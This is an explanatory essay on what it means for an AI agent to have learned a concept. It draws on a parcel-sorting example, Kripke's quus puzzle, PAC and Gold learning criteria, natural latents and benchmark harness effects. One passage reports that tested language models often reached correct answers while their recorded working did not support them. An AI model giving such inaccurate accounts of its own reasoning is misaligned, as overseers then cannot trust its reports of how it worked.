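# Criteria for saying that an AI agent has learned a concept

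## What the claim says and what has to be judged

AI researchers say that an agent has learned a concept when experience has enabled it to distinguish cases where the concept applies from cases where it does not. The concept may be an everyday one, such as *chair*, or a technical one, such as *legal move in chess*. An agent here is any system that takes in information about a case and responds to it, such as an image classifier, a robot, or a chatbot that runs on a large language model (a neural network trained to predict text). In the usual machine-learning sense, given in an entry on the online forum LessWrong, a neural network has learned "picture of a cat" if it can reliably distinguish pictures of cats from pictures of anything else.

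That is good enough for conversation, but a judge needs to know how reliably the network must succeed and on which pictures, whether it still counts if it needs a file of notes, and whether a stored list of cat pictures would count. Heinz (2012), in *Computational Theories of Learning and Developmental Psycholinguistics*, argues that nobody can check whether a computer has learned something until somebody defines learning, and that the meaningful debates in the field are mostly about that definition.

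### The vocabulary, and a parcel depot

An *instance* is one case to which a concept may or may not apply, such as a picture or a proposed chess move. All the instances under consideration make up the *instance space*, and those to which the concept applies make up the concept's *extension*. The *target concept* is the one the agent is supposed to have learned.

Suppose an agent at a depot decides which parcels go onto a padded belt. A scanner tells it whether each parcel contains glass, carries a warning sticker, is heavy and is going abroad. These four yes/no features allow 16 kinds of parcel, which make up the instance space. The agent only has to find out which feature matters, not recognise glass in an X-ray image. The staff have corrected its choices for some weeks and now say that it has learned the target concept, *contains glass*.

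A rival concept is *carries a warning sticker*. Senders nearly always put stickers on glass and rarely on anything else, so in ordinary traffic the two concepts differ on only 1 parcel in 1,000. Examples are an unmarked box of tumblers and boots in a reused carton that still has its old sticker.

The *hypothesis* is the rule or program for classifying instances that a learner has arrived at. Heinz treats every learner, whether a neural network or a statistical program, as a function that takes a finite sequence of experience and returns a grammar, meaning a finite description of a language. The output has to be a description because a language can contain infinitely many sentences, too many for any learner to list. The same account fits the depot if "sorting rule" replaces "grammar", except that a list is possible there because there are only 16 kinds of parcel. One agent might check the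 glass feature, while another looks up each parcel in a table of 16 lines. These agents would have different hypotheses but sort every parcel the same way.

A hypothesis is abstract, and the *learned state* is the condition of the agent that embodies it. This can be the condition of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its memory, or its activations (the temporary values inside the network while it handles an input). A *learning criterion* is a stated condition that a learner or its hypothesis must meet to count as having learned. Heinz lists several choices that go into a criterion, including whether the learner sees only examples of the concept or also counterexamples, and whether its final hypothesis must be exactly right or only close enough.

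### One extension, two concepts

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) uses the example of a metro to explain two ways to define a concept. An extensional definition points to every metro system on earth. An intensional definition gives the properties that something must have to be a metro. The properties determine the extension, but not the reverse, because different properties can pick out exactly the same things.

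Two different concepts can apply to exactly the same instances when the instance space is too narrow. For example, a triangle has three equal sides if and only if it has three equal angles, so *equilateral* and *equiangular* apply to the same triangles. A program that measures sides and a program that measures angles will therefore agree on every triangle. They will disagree once four-sided figures are included, because a non-square rhombus has equal sides but unequal angles.

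*Contains glass* and *carries a warning sticker* are easier to separate, because the 16 kinds include parcels with one and not the other. But if, in a particular week, every parcel with glass had a sticker and no other parcel did, the two concepts would have the same extension for that week's parcels, and the agent's sorting of them could not show which concept it followed. A harder pair to separate would be *contains glass* and *contains something on the insurer's list of fragile materials*, in a year when glass is the only entry on the list. No sorting test on the 16 kinds could tell those apart, although the two concepts would differ over parcels containing porcelain but no glass if the insurer added porcelain to the list.

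So an agent can match a concept's extension without having learned the concept. What else it needs depends on what a concept is, and *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) notes that there is no single agreed standard for that.

### Four claims in one sentence

Someone who says "the agent has learned *contains glass*" could mean any of these:

1. *Learnability*: the depot's training method can learn concepts of this kind.
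2. *Present state*: this agent now has a learned state that matches the target.
3. *History*: this agent came to that state by learning.
4. *Knowledge*: this agent knows, or understands, what it is for a parcel to contain glass.

The learnability claim is about a method and a whole class of concepts. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, counts a concept as learned once a machine has deduced a program for recognising it, and asks which classes of concepts a machine could learn in a feasible number of steps. The question has to be about classes because, if the target were known in advance to be *contains glass*, a method that ignored all experience and always announced the glass rule would succeed every time. A good method has to find whichever concept in the class is the target. It can still fail on a particular run, for example because the staff stopped correcting the agent after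 a day, so a theorem about the method doesn't establish that this agent now sorts by glass. An agent may also sort by glass even though nobody has proved anything about how it could have learned to.

An engineer could make the present-state claim true by typing in the rule. The history claim would then be false, at least in Valiant's usage, where learning means acquisition by any means other than explicit programming. The distinction isn't sharp, and Valiant regards many familiar ways of learning as hybrids. Telling a chatbot "glass goes on the padded belt" seems to be a hybrid, because the chatbot is given the rule but has to interpret the sentence before it can sort anything. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) concludes that a report that "the model learned the concept" is incomplete until it states whether someone supplied the criterion or the system inferred or retained it.

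An agent can also have learned a concept that it no longer has. It may have learned to sort by glass in March and lost the ability in June, when new training on different goods overwrote the relevant weights. Past success also doesn't guarantee that an agent can still learn more. Wu points out that an episode of learning may have depended on resources that are no longer there. For the depot's agent, these would include the staff who corrected it and the procedure that used their corrections to update its weights.

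People most easily make mistakes about the knowledge claim, because "it sorts by glass" and "it knows which ones are glass" sound equivalent. An agent could sort all 16 kinds without a mistake, and a sceptic could still deny that it understands anything about glass, since the only information it receives about glass is a yes or a no. Some accounts of understanding require a suitable causal connection with the thing understood, and some require conscious experience, but a sorting record can't show whether the agent has either.

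### Bearer, time, domain and tolerance

A checkable version of the staff's claim would be: "The sorting network, with its weights as of 1 March and no outside memory, agrees with *contains glass* on this depot's ordinary traffic, except for at most 1 parcel in 10,000." This specifies a bearer, a time, a domain and a tolerance. If any of these is missing, two people can accept the same sentence but expect different things from the agent.

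The bearer is whatever is supposed to have the concept, and in present systems it is easy to lose track of. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes three places where a system based on a language model can hold information. The weights stay fixed during ordinary use. The context is the text in front of the model at that moment, including the conversation so far. External memory, such as logs, user profiles and documents, holds material that the surrounding software copies into the context. If the depot's agent sorts correctly only because a notes file contains the line "glass: padded belt", then the network together with its file has the learned state, and the network alone may not. During training, the bearer could include the network, the procedure that adjusts it and the people who supply the corrections.

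This makes a measurable difference on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player must discover. In September 2026 ARC Prize published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports the model's results under two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. With a harness that carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at maximum reasoning effort and 17.5% at low effort. With a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, it scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 98.0% at low effort.

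OpenAI had found the same kind of gap with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. As OpenAI explained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped its oldest moves. The model could see a record of recent moves with brief notes, but it had to work out the game afresh each turn, because whatever it had learned was in the context and the harness removed much of it. The question of whether this model can learn the rules of a new game therefore has no answer until the harness and its settings are specified.

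Views differ on where to draw the boundary. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a language model with its core mathematical function, which takes a list of tokens (pieces of text) and returns a score for each possible next token. They treat everything else, including the method of choosing a token from those scores, the filters and the hidden instructions, as background conditions of the test. One of their reasons is that researchers routinely vary those conditions while speaking of the same model. Lin would have evaluators assess the whole deployed configuration. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes that a chatbot's belief-like states belong to a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of one conversation.

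Whether to attribute a learned concept to the core function or to the whole configuration seems to be mostly a matter of convenience. The core function is the better choice for comparing two networks, and the whole configuration is better for a depot manager deciding whether to switch the system on. It is a mistake to switch between them partway through, by testing a network with its notes file and then crediting the network alone.

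The bearer of a concept usually determines how long the concept lasts. A concept in the weights lasts until somebody changes the weights. One in the context lasts until the conversation ends or the relevant text drops out, and one in a notes file lasts until somebody deletes the file. A claim about the depot's agent with its file could therefore be true at noon and false at one o'clock, even if the network hasn't changed.

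The domain is the range of instances the claim covers, together with how often each kind turns up. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* gives the example of a child who adds positive numbers correctly but fails with negative ones. The child has learned addition only in part, but could also be called fully competent in a smaller domain. The mix of cases matters as much as the range. Suppose a second depot handles the same 16 kinds of parcel, but its customers reuse old cartons all the time, so parcels with stickers but no glass are common. An agent that followed stickers would do well at the first depot and badly at the second.

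The *error* of a hypothesis is the probability that it disagrees with the target on an instance drawn from a stated distribution, such as a depot's ordinary traffic. The *tolerance* is the largest error that the claim allows. Suppose the staff will accept 1 mistake in 100 on ordinary traffic. Then an agent that follows stickers and ignores glass has "learned *contains glass*" by their criterion. That may be enough if they only want fewer breakages. If they want the agent to recognize glass itself, they need a stricter tolerance or a different mix of parcels.

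### Evidence of learning, and what learning consists in

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP uses a table of past observations and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes the distance from Newton's laws, ignoring air resistance, and gets 76%. Dr Benchmark says that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding because it scores higher. Dr Decode prefers EQUATION because its formula captures how distance depends on time. They agree about every score, but Dr Benchmark takes the score to be at least part of what understanding is, while Dr Decode takes it to be only indirect evidence of something inside the program.

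The same dispute can arise at the depot over a long run of correctly sorted parcels. On one view, having learned *contains glass* consists in sorting correctly, so the run is a sample of what is being judged. If it instead consists in having an internal state that tracks glass, the run is a symptom, and a judge would also want to look inside the agent. Both views normally require an inference. Chen and colleagues observe that researchers who rely on test scores rarely care about the test items themselves and take success on them as a sign of some more general ability. The depot is unusual because it has only 16 kinds of parcel, so somebody could test them all. If the agent treats parcels of the same kind alike, someone who holds the first view would then have nothing left to infer about its sorting. Someone who holds the second would still want to know whether the agent checks the glass feature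 or consults a table.

A test result is good evidence for a claim only to the extent that the test matches the claim. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man, Kevin, who can supposedly tell Ming vases from forgeries. Testing him on Yuan vases is evidence about that ability only if Yuan and Ming vases are similar enough. Ordinary parcels are also a poor test of *contains glass*, because following the stickers gives the same answer as checking for glass on nearly all of them. When the evidence is narrower than the claim, Chen and colleagues recommend narrowing the claim, by limiting either which system it covers or what that system is supposed to understand.

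A judge therefore first specifies the target concept and chooses a learning criterion, then tests the agent's behaviour and examines its internal state. The judge next distinguishes a concept the agent lacks from one it has but does not use, and applying a concept from acquiring or keeping it. It only then becomes worth asking whether an agent that passes has the concept, and knows what people say it knows, in the ordinary sense of "has" and "knows".

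## Specifying the target concept

Counting an agent's mistakes requires correct answers from a source other than the agent. The source can be an explicit rule, labelled examples, the verdicts of an expert or panel, or the way a community uses a word. Most real target concepts draw on more than one of these, and none of them specifies a concept completely.

### Sources of right answers

An explicit rule works especially well for *legal move in chess*, because the rules of chess settle every position, including those nobody has ever reached, and two people who apply them carefully will agree. Nobody has a rule like that for *chair*. Even where a rule exists, somebody has to decide how its words apply to particular cases. For example, "Glass goes on the padded belt" doesn't settle what the depot should do with a phone that has a glass screen. The scanner will still classify the phone as glass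 or not glass, but only because whoever set it up made that decision, perhaps without noticing.

Labelled examples suit concepts that people recognise easily but struggle to define. They also take little effort to collect, since the depot's staff produce one every time they correct the agent. However, correct labels can also fit a concept nobody intended. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) mentions an image classifier for which the label "wolf" came to mean the snow behind the wolves, which could happen even if people had labelled every picture correctly.

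An expert or a panel can rule on new cases, which a fixed set of labels can't do. But panels disagree, and the remedy depends on why. If a tired labeller slipped, a second look or a majority vote will usually correct the mistake. If one labeller counts phones as glass and another doesn't, they have different concepts, and recruiting more labellers only measures the split more precisely. A majority vote then records a 6–5 split as the same "yes" as a unanimous verdict. If phones make up 3 parcels in 1,000, nobody can check a claim that the agent errs on at most 1 parcel in 10,000 until somebody decides whether phones count as glass, because phones alone could account for 30 errors in 10,000. Using a single expert avoids the split but makes that person's quirks part of the target.

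The remaining option is to defer to usage. Nunes and Antunes (2024), in *Machines of Meaning*, define a symbol as the rendering of a social norm. A newcomer connects it to the world by dealing with the people who use it and by experiencing the situations in which it matters. On that view, usage is the natural authority for *chair* or *rhyme*, and it extends to new cases as speakers apply the words to them. But somebody has to specify whose usage counts, and at what time. "Lawn" rhymes with "born" for most people in the south of England but not for most Americans. Usage also changes over time. Rane and colleagues point out that "atom" comes from a Greek word for indivisible. Usage may also be too loose. The depot's staff probably say "plastic glasses", but those don't belong on the padded belt.

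### What labels leave open

Labels alone give no reason to sort an unlabelled kind of parcel one way rather than the other. Each of the 16 kinds either goes on the padded belt or doesn't, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible extensions. If the staff label 10 kinds correctly, 2⁶ = 64 extensions still fit the labels. For each of the six unlabelled kinds, 32 of these extensions include it and 32 exclude it. The remaining extensions are still evenly split when only one kind is unlabelled. Labels for all 16 kinds would fix the extension, but they wouldn't settle whether the target concept is *contains glass* or the insurer's list.

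Ten labels would at least eliminate the sticker rule. *Contains glass* and *carries a warning sticker* agree on only 8 of the 16 kinds, so at least two of the ten labels must contradict the sticker rule. In ordinary traffic, though, the staff could correct the agent for weeks and see only those eight kinds, which would leave 256 possible extensions, including both concepts.

Learners get around this by assuming that the target is one of a limited set of rules. Suppose the agent considers only four rules, each of which sends a parcel to the padded belt if and only if it has one particular feature. Two labelled parcels are then enough to identify the rule. A light domestic parcel with glass and a sticker goes on the padded belt, which rules out weight and destination. A light domestic parcel with glass and no sticker also goes there, which rules out stickers and leaves only glass. The assumption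 had already excluded 65,532 extensions before anyone labelled a parcel. A judge who specifies a target by examples alone is relying on the agent to make the right assumption.

### Grue and quus

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point about prediction. Something is *grue* if it is green before a certain time and blue from then on. Every emerald examined before that time fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well.

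The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Basic Formal Definitions* gives a version that counts emeralds instead of using a clock. If all emeralds are grue(3), the first two observed are green and all the later ones are blue. A thousand green emeralds rule out grue(3), but grue(1001), grue(1002) and infinitely many others remain possible. A learner who follows the "natural projection rule" conjectures that all emeralds are green as long as only green ones appear, and switches to the matching grue hypothesis at the first blue one. That learner will eventually settle on the truth, as identification in the limit requires, but only under the background assumption that the colour changes at most once. Without that assumption, the emeralds could be green, then blue, then green again, which fits neither sort of hypothesis.

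Saul Kripke's argument, from his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, goes further. He defines a function called *quus*:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise 5.

In a version of Kripke's puzzle, a woman who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 plus 57, and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5, because by "plus" she has always meant quus, a function that agrees with addition on every sum she has done before. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, the sceptic grants her a perfect memory and access to every fact about her mind and behaviour, then asks which of those facts makes it true that she meant plus. Goodman's puzzle is about what the evidence supports, whereas Kripke's would remain even if all the evidence were in.

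She might reply that she learned a rule: count out x marbles, count out y marbles, combine the heaps and count all the marbles. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives the sceptic's answer that by "count" she may have meant "quount", an operation whose results match quus just as the results of counting match plus. If she explains "count" by another rule, the sceptic can reinterpret that rule too. So an explicit rule can't fix the target concept by itself. At some point people have to apply the rule's words the same way without a further rule.

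Someone judging whether an agent has learned the concept "glass" can be unsure both what the concept covers and which rule the agent follows. The staff's past use of the word may not settle whether a phone or a ceramic hob counts as glass, and the agent's record of correct sorting fits many rules besides the intended one.

### A Kripkean demand on evaluation

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, October 2026) applies the argument to the testing of language models. It compares a model's training data to the woman's past sums. Success on new questions that resemble the old ones only lengthens the finite record. The paper argues that evaluators should test two capacities that could allow a model to apply a rule beyond its examples. Abstraction replaces the particular values in a case with variables, which yields a function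 that applies to new values. Recursion applies a fixed procedure to its own output for as many rounds as the case needs.

One study tested ten open models with between 135 million and 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights). One experiment used 214 school word problems. In an illustrative case, a woman gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. The model had to produce the formula (a − b − c)d, then use its own formula on a matching problem about a laboratory's ceramic blanks. An ordinary test would have rated Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, a larger and a smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba, about equal, since they solved the matching problems directly 91.6% and 90.2% of the time. When they had to use their own formulas, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%.

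With 13-digit quantities, the larger model's score using its formula fell to 43.5%. Long arithmetic, rather than poor abstraction, seems to account for most of the fall, because the same model scored only 45.3% when it solved the problems directly with the same values.

In the recursion experiment, Barman and colleagues gave each model a digit-by-digit rule for addition and asked it to record every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but only 24 of those came with a correct record. In one case, its recorded steps led to 100000, but its answer line gave the correct sum, 96460. At 35 digits, it got 39 of 100 right. In a geometry experiment, where each prompt stated the criterion for a yes or no answer, OLMo-2-32B answered 57.4% of problems correctly but gave sound working on only 17.6%. The correct answer was yes for half the problems, so guessing would have got about 50% right.

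These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the Qwen3 models ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026. Scoring the answer and the use of the rule separately is still a good method. It doesn't defeat Kripke's sceptic, because a model that added perfectly up to 35 digits could do something else at 36, and a test of abstraction also covers only finitely many cases. Such tests can refute particular rival hypotheses, such as "adds correctly up to ten digits and then doesn't", and that is enough for a judge if those hypotheses are the ones that matter.

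### Whether the replies to Kripke help a judge

Philosophers have tried to answer the sceptic, mostly with human speakers in mind. Some of their answers work better for machines, because a judge already has a target concept and only needs to find out whether the agent matches it. This is easier than Kripke's task of finding a fact that makes it true that a speaker means plus.

The obvious appeal is to simplicity, since quus has an arbitrary break at 57. In David Lewis's version, some properties are more natural than others, and quadding is worse than adding "by a disjunction". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one objection is that people know what they mean by "plus" without inferring it from the simplest account of their past sums. That objection doesn't apply to a judge, who sees the agent only from outside and has to infer which concept it has learned.

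Simplicity depends on the vocabulary. If *bleen* means blue before the chosen time and green afterwards, then someone who starts with *grue* and *bleen* has to define *green* as "grue before that time and bleen after it". A network's starting vocabulary may be nothing like ours. For a classifier that works from pixels, a white background may well be simpler than a wolf. So simplicity can help a judge somewhat in guessing what an agent has learned, but it will sometimes favor the rival concept over the target.

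Another reply appeals to the speaker's dispositions, meaning what they would answer if asked. Human dispositions don't cover every case, because some numbers are too long for anyone to take in. Simon Blackburn answers that a glass that will never be on Alpha Centauri is still disposed to break there. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass could be there and still be the same glass, whereas a person would need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. This difficulty doesn't arise at the depot, because a judge can copy the agent and test the copies on all 16 kinds.

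Dispositions also include mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19, and if her dispositions fix what she means, then 28 is the right answer to her question. A judge can avoid that conclusion by specifying the target separately from the agent's dispositions, which describe well what the agent does but can't supply the standard for judging it. If the agent sends heavy parcels with glass to the ordinary belt, its dispositions fit *contains glass and is not heavy* perfectly, but the staff's target was *contains glass*, so these are errors.

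Kripke's answer, on Wittgenstein's behalf, is that a community may say that someone means plus when her answers agree with theirs often enough. Blackburn objects that a community's dispositions are finite too, so the whole community could be following a quus-like rule. The objection seems philosophically right, but a judge can still use the community's answers as the standard, because the depot wants its agent to agree with its own staff. A community also has the advantage that one can ask it about a new case. Barman and colleagues observe that a speaker faces continuing correction, while a model under test faces a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgements. This limitation comes from using a benchmark; the depot's staff corrected their agent for weeks and could go on doing so. Their corrections would settle which answers count as right, though not what inside the agent produces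 them.

### When agent and judge divide the world differently

The discussion so far assumes that the judge and the agent describe parcels with the same four features, but often they won't share a vocabulary. W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" and point at a rabbit. The word could mean *rabbit* or *undetached rabbit part*, and pointing doesn't show which. Rane and colleagues also describe a young child who watches someone pour equal amounts of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and says that the tall one has more. The adult has a concept of volume that the child lacks. If the child uses "more" to mean "higher", correcting individual answers may not be enough to teach that concept.

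It would help to know when one agent's variables are bound to be translatable into another's. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result about this. Take two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the observations with *latent* variables, which are quantities that appear in the agent's model but that nobody observes directly. Alice's variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

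1. *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
2. *Redundancy*: either observation is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

If Λ meets both conditions and Bob's variables also satisfy mediation, then Λ is a function of Bob's variables. This is because Λ can be determined from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so it is information they share, and any variable that makes them conditionally independent must contain all the information they share.

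For example, suppose a consignment has two cartons with tape of the same colour, and each carton has its own random serial number. X₁ and X₂ are the scans of the two cartons. The tape colour meets both conditions, because either scan reveals it and, once it is known, one scan doesn't help predict the other. Now suppose Bob's model uses the sender instead, and each sender always uses one colour. Once the sender is known, the scans are also independent, so the theorem applies, and the sender determines the colour. The colour may not determine the sender, since two senders may both use red tape. Translation works in both directions if Bob's variable is also a natural latent.

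The result assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two observations, agree on how to divide the world into those two, and each have variables that account for everything the observations have in common. A natural latent must also exist, and many pairs of observations have none. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* presents the conditions as a low-level tool and suggests that everyday concepts such as *car* and *tree* will need more complicated structures built from them. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't specify which of Bob's variables, or which directions in a network's activations, it should start from.

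Bob's variable could be the whole scan of the first carton, since the two scans are trivially independent given that variable. Wentworth and Lorell use this case to show that redundancy is necessary. If Bob might keep only one scan, Alice's variable is guaranteed to be recoverable from his only if each scan reveals it. But if Bob stores raw scans, he may never have separated colour from serial number, and few people would say that he has learned *tape colour*. A guarantee of translation is therefore not enough to show that the other agent has the concept.

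The other limit is that the theorem allows small errors, measured in bits of leftover uncertainty. At the depot, glass and stickers disagree on 1 parcel in 1,000, so knowing whether a parcel has one leaves less than 0.012 bits of uncertainty about whether it has the other. If X₁ is the glass reading and X₂ the sticker reading, *contains glass* and *carries a warning sticker* are both approximate natural latents, and each translates almost perfectly into the other. The difference the judge cares about falls within the allowed error.

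### Concepts before values

Some researchers argue that people and machines must agree on concepts before they can agree on values. For example, an adult and a child who both want equal shares of juice might still quarrel, because one compares volumes and the other compares heights. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives a more general reason. People value things like friends and trees as they picture them, and did so long before anyone knew of quantum fields. A machine needs some counterpart of those pictures to pursue what people value.

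*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) formalizes the argument using inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and infers what rewards that person is seeking. Such programs usually assume that the person plans with an accurate picture of the surroundings. Suppose Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food place, but she can reach the bakery only through a building that she wrongly thinks is locked, so she buys her coffee at the fast-food place. A program that assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers the fast-food place.

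Their remedy is to infer Alice's rewards together with her *construal*, the simplified picture she plans with. They tried it on simulated walkers in three mazes, where some walls had gaps. One walker preferred a pink goal but didn't notice gaps, so it reached pink in one maze and settled for yellow in the other two. The standard program wrongly inferred, with high confidence, that this walker preferred yellow. The program that also inferred the construal correctly identified the preference for pink. A hundred people who watched the same routes reasoned much as the second program did.

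This is good evidence that one can misread someone's values by misreading how they picture the situation. It is weaker evidence about concepts in particular, because Alice may understand *unlocked building* and just be wrong about this door. It also doesn't show that agreement on concepts has to come before agreement on values, since the successful program worked out both at once. The argument does support the claim that a value stated in words, such as "protect the glass", is only as definite as the concepts in it.

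### What to write down

A specification should therefore be explicit about the places where judge, staff and agent could diverge without noticing. For the depot it might read:

1. *Domain*: parcels that this depot accepts, in the proportions of last year's traffic, as the scanner's four features describe them.
2. *Rule and source of labels*: a parcel contains glass if anything in it has a glass part that could shatter. Two members of staff open each sampled parcel and decide separately, without seeing the scanner's reading.
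3. *Borderline cases*: phones count and glass fibre doesn't. If the two disagree, a supervisor decides and adds the ruling to the rule. Parcels that nobody can settle stay out of the error count, and the depot reports how many there were.
4. *Named rivals*: *carries a warning sticker*; *contains glass and is not heavy*; *contains something on the insurer's list*; *the scanner reports glass*.

For each rival concept, the specification should describe a case where only one of the rival and the target applies, ideally one half of a minimal pair, or state that the domain contains no such case. A box of glass tumblers with no sticker separates "contains glass" from "has a sticker". Separating "contains glass" from "the scanner reports glass" is harder, because the agent knows about glass only through the scanner. Those two concepts differ when the scanner misreads a parcel, and detecting the misreading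 requires opening the parcel.

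## Choosing a formal learning criterion

Once the depot's staff have written down what *contains glass* covers, they still have to decide what an agent must do to count as having learned it. They could require it to sort every parcel correctly or only nearly every parcel, and to do so by a known date or only eventually. They must also decide whether it matters how the agent arrived at its rule. Theorists' definitions of learning differ on these points, so an agent can meet one definition and fail another.

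### Deducing a program, and improving with experience

Valiant counts a concept as learned only if the machine deduced its program for recognising the concept, rather than receiving it from outside. This condition is hard to enforce because a teacher who chooses the examples can use them as a code, and Valiant points out that two different examples are enough. At the depot, somebody could spell out the glass rule in binary by showing the agent a box of tumblers for each 1 and a book for each 0. The training record would contain only correctly labelled parcels, even though the agent had been given its program.

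Valiant prevents this by drawing the examples at random. The learner can call a routine named EXAMPLES, which returns positive instances of the concept, each kind as often as it occurs in nature. In some versions, the learner can also ask an ORACLE about a particular case.

A learner of *conjunctions*, rules that require certain features to be present and others absent, needs only EXAMPLES. It starts with every possible condition: glass, no glass, sticker, no sticker, and so on for weight and destination. Each example then removes the conditions it violates. A light domestic parcel with glass and a sticker leaves "glass, sticker, light and domestic". If the next parcel is heavy and going abroad, but also has glass and a sticker, only "glass and sticker" remains. The agent will keep that rule until it receives an example with glass but no sticker.

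Valiant's definition allows errors in one direction only. The program must never classify a negative case as positive, but it may miss a small share of positive cases, as "glass and sticker" does. For the depot, missed positives are the worse error, because unmarked tumblers will go on the ordinary belt and may break, whereas boots on the padded belt would only take up room. Valiant accepted that allowing errors in both directions might suit other problems, and later definitions usually allow both.

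The computer scientist Tom Mitchell instead defined learning in terms of improvement. As given in Imperial College London's *Definitions of Machine Learning*, his definition is that a program learns from some experience if that experience raises its score on a stated measure for a stated class of tasks. University of Washington's *Introduction to Computational Linguistics* quotes Mitchell's point that a learning problem is well defined once somebody has fully specified the task, the measure and the experience. For the depot, the task could be sorting ordinary parcels, the measure could be the share sorted correctly, and the experience could be the staff's corrections.

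An agent that went from 50% to 60% would have learned by Mitchell's definition, though nobody would say that it had learned *contains glass*. An agent programmed with the glass rule would score 100% before and after the corrections, so it would have learned nothing. The definition therefore describes a change in the agent and sets no standard for the resulting state. The change may also have a cause other than the corrections. If the depot replaced a faulty scanner in the same weeks, a copy of the agent that received no corrections might have improved just as much.

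### Right in the end

*Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) describes a stricter standard, which E. Mark Gold proposed in a 1967 paper on learning languages. A language is a set of sentences. The learner receives an endless sequence of sentences from the target language, in which every sentence appears at least once, and guesses a language after each one. It *identifies* the target *in the limit* if, after some point, all its guesses are correct. It learns a class of languages if it does this for every language in the class, whatever the order of the sentences.

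The standard applies to other concepts too. Suppose the depot's agent sees only parcels that belong on the padded belt, and always guesses that the extension consists of exactly the kinds it has seen so far. Eight of the 16 kinds contain glass, so the agent will change its guess at most seven times after the first parcel, and its guess will stay correct once it has seen the eighth kind. The same method would work for any of the 65,536 possible extensions.

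But the agent can't tell when it has reached the right extension. It would have seen the same parcels so far if the target had included a ninth kind that was slow to appear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* makes the point with an ornithologist who wants to know whether all ravens are black. A bold ornithologist answers yes after the first black raven and changes the answer if a raven of another colour appears. A sceptical one gives no answer until the evidence settles the matter. The bold ornithologist ends up right in either case, while the sceptic never answers if every raven is black. But even the bold ornithologist can't be certain that all ravens are black, however many black ones turn up.

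Identification in the limit is possible even when no finite evidence could refute a wrong guess. Suppose that either all ravens are black with finitely many exceptions, or all are white with finitely many exceptions. Any finite sequence of ravens fits both hypotheses. A method that switches whenever more than 70% of the ravens so far contradict its current guess will still settle on the true hypothesis, because the exceptions eventually run out.

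A judge who knows only that an agent's method identifies the target in the limit therefore knows very little about the agent's current state. The agent may be wrong today, and if only a rare kind of parcel would correct it, it could stay wrong for as long as the depot operates.

Some classes cannot be learned by any learner of this sort. For example, a customer's parcels might have tracking numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and an insurer might cover either the first *n*, for some *n*, or all of them. The learner sees only covered parcels and has to work out which parcels are covered.

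We can make any learner fail by choosing which parcels to show it. We show it parcel 1 repeatedly until it guesses "only the first", then parcels 1 and 2 in turn until it guesses "the first two", then parcels 1 to 3, and so on. If the learner gets stuck at some stage, it keeps seeing all of the first *n* parcels and no others without ever guessing "the first *n*", so it fails when that is the cover. If it never gets stuck, it sees every tracking number, so the right answer is "all of them", but it fails because it changes its guess infinitely often.

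The argument applies to any class that contains all finite languages and one infinite language, because the infinite language always contains a growing chain of finite ones. It makes no assumption about how the learner works. Johnson stresses this because several writers had thought that a suitable bias, such as a preference for general hypotheses, would get around the theorem. The difficulty comes from how the candidate languages overlap, not from their complexity, since "the first *n* parcels" is a very simple concept. An infinite class of languages, no two of which share a sentence, would be easy to learn because one sentence would identify the target.

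Negative examples remove the difficulty in the insurance case. Until the learner sees a parcel that the insurer doesn't cover, it can guess that all parcels are covered. After that, it can guess that the cover ends at the highest covered number it has seen.

Gold also considered *finite identification*, in which the learner must announce its success. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, an online blueprint of the theory's definitions, describes a learner that gives no guess for a while and then outputs a single hypothesis, which must be correct and final. It also notes that the class of all finite languages meets Gold's first criterion but not this one. A learner that always guesses the set of sentences seen so far will eventually be right, but it can't announce success because it can never rule out that a new sentence will appear.

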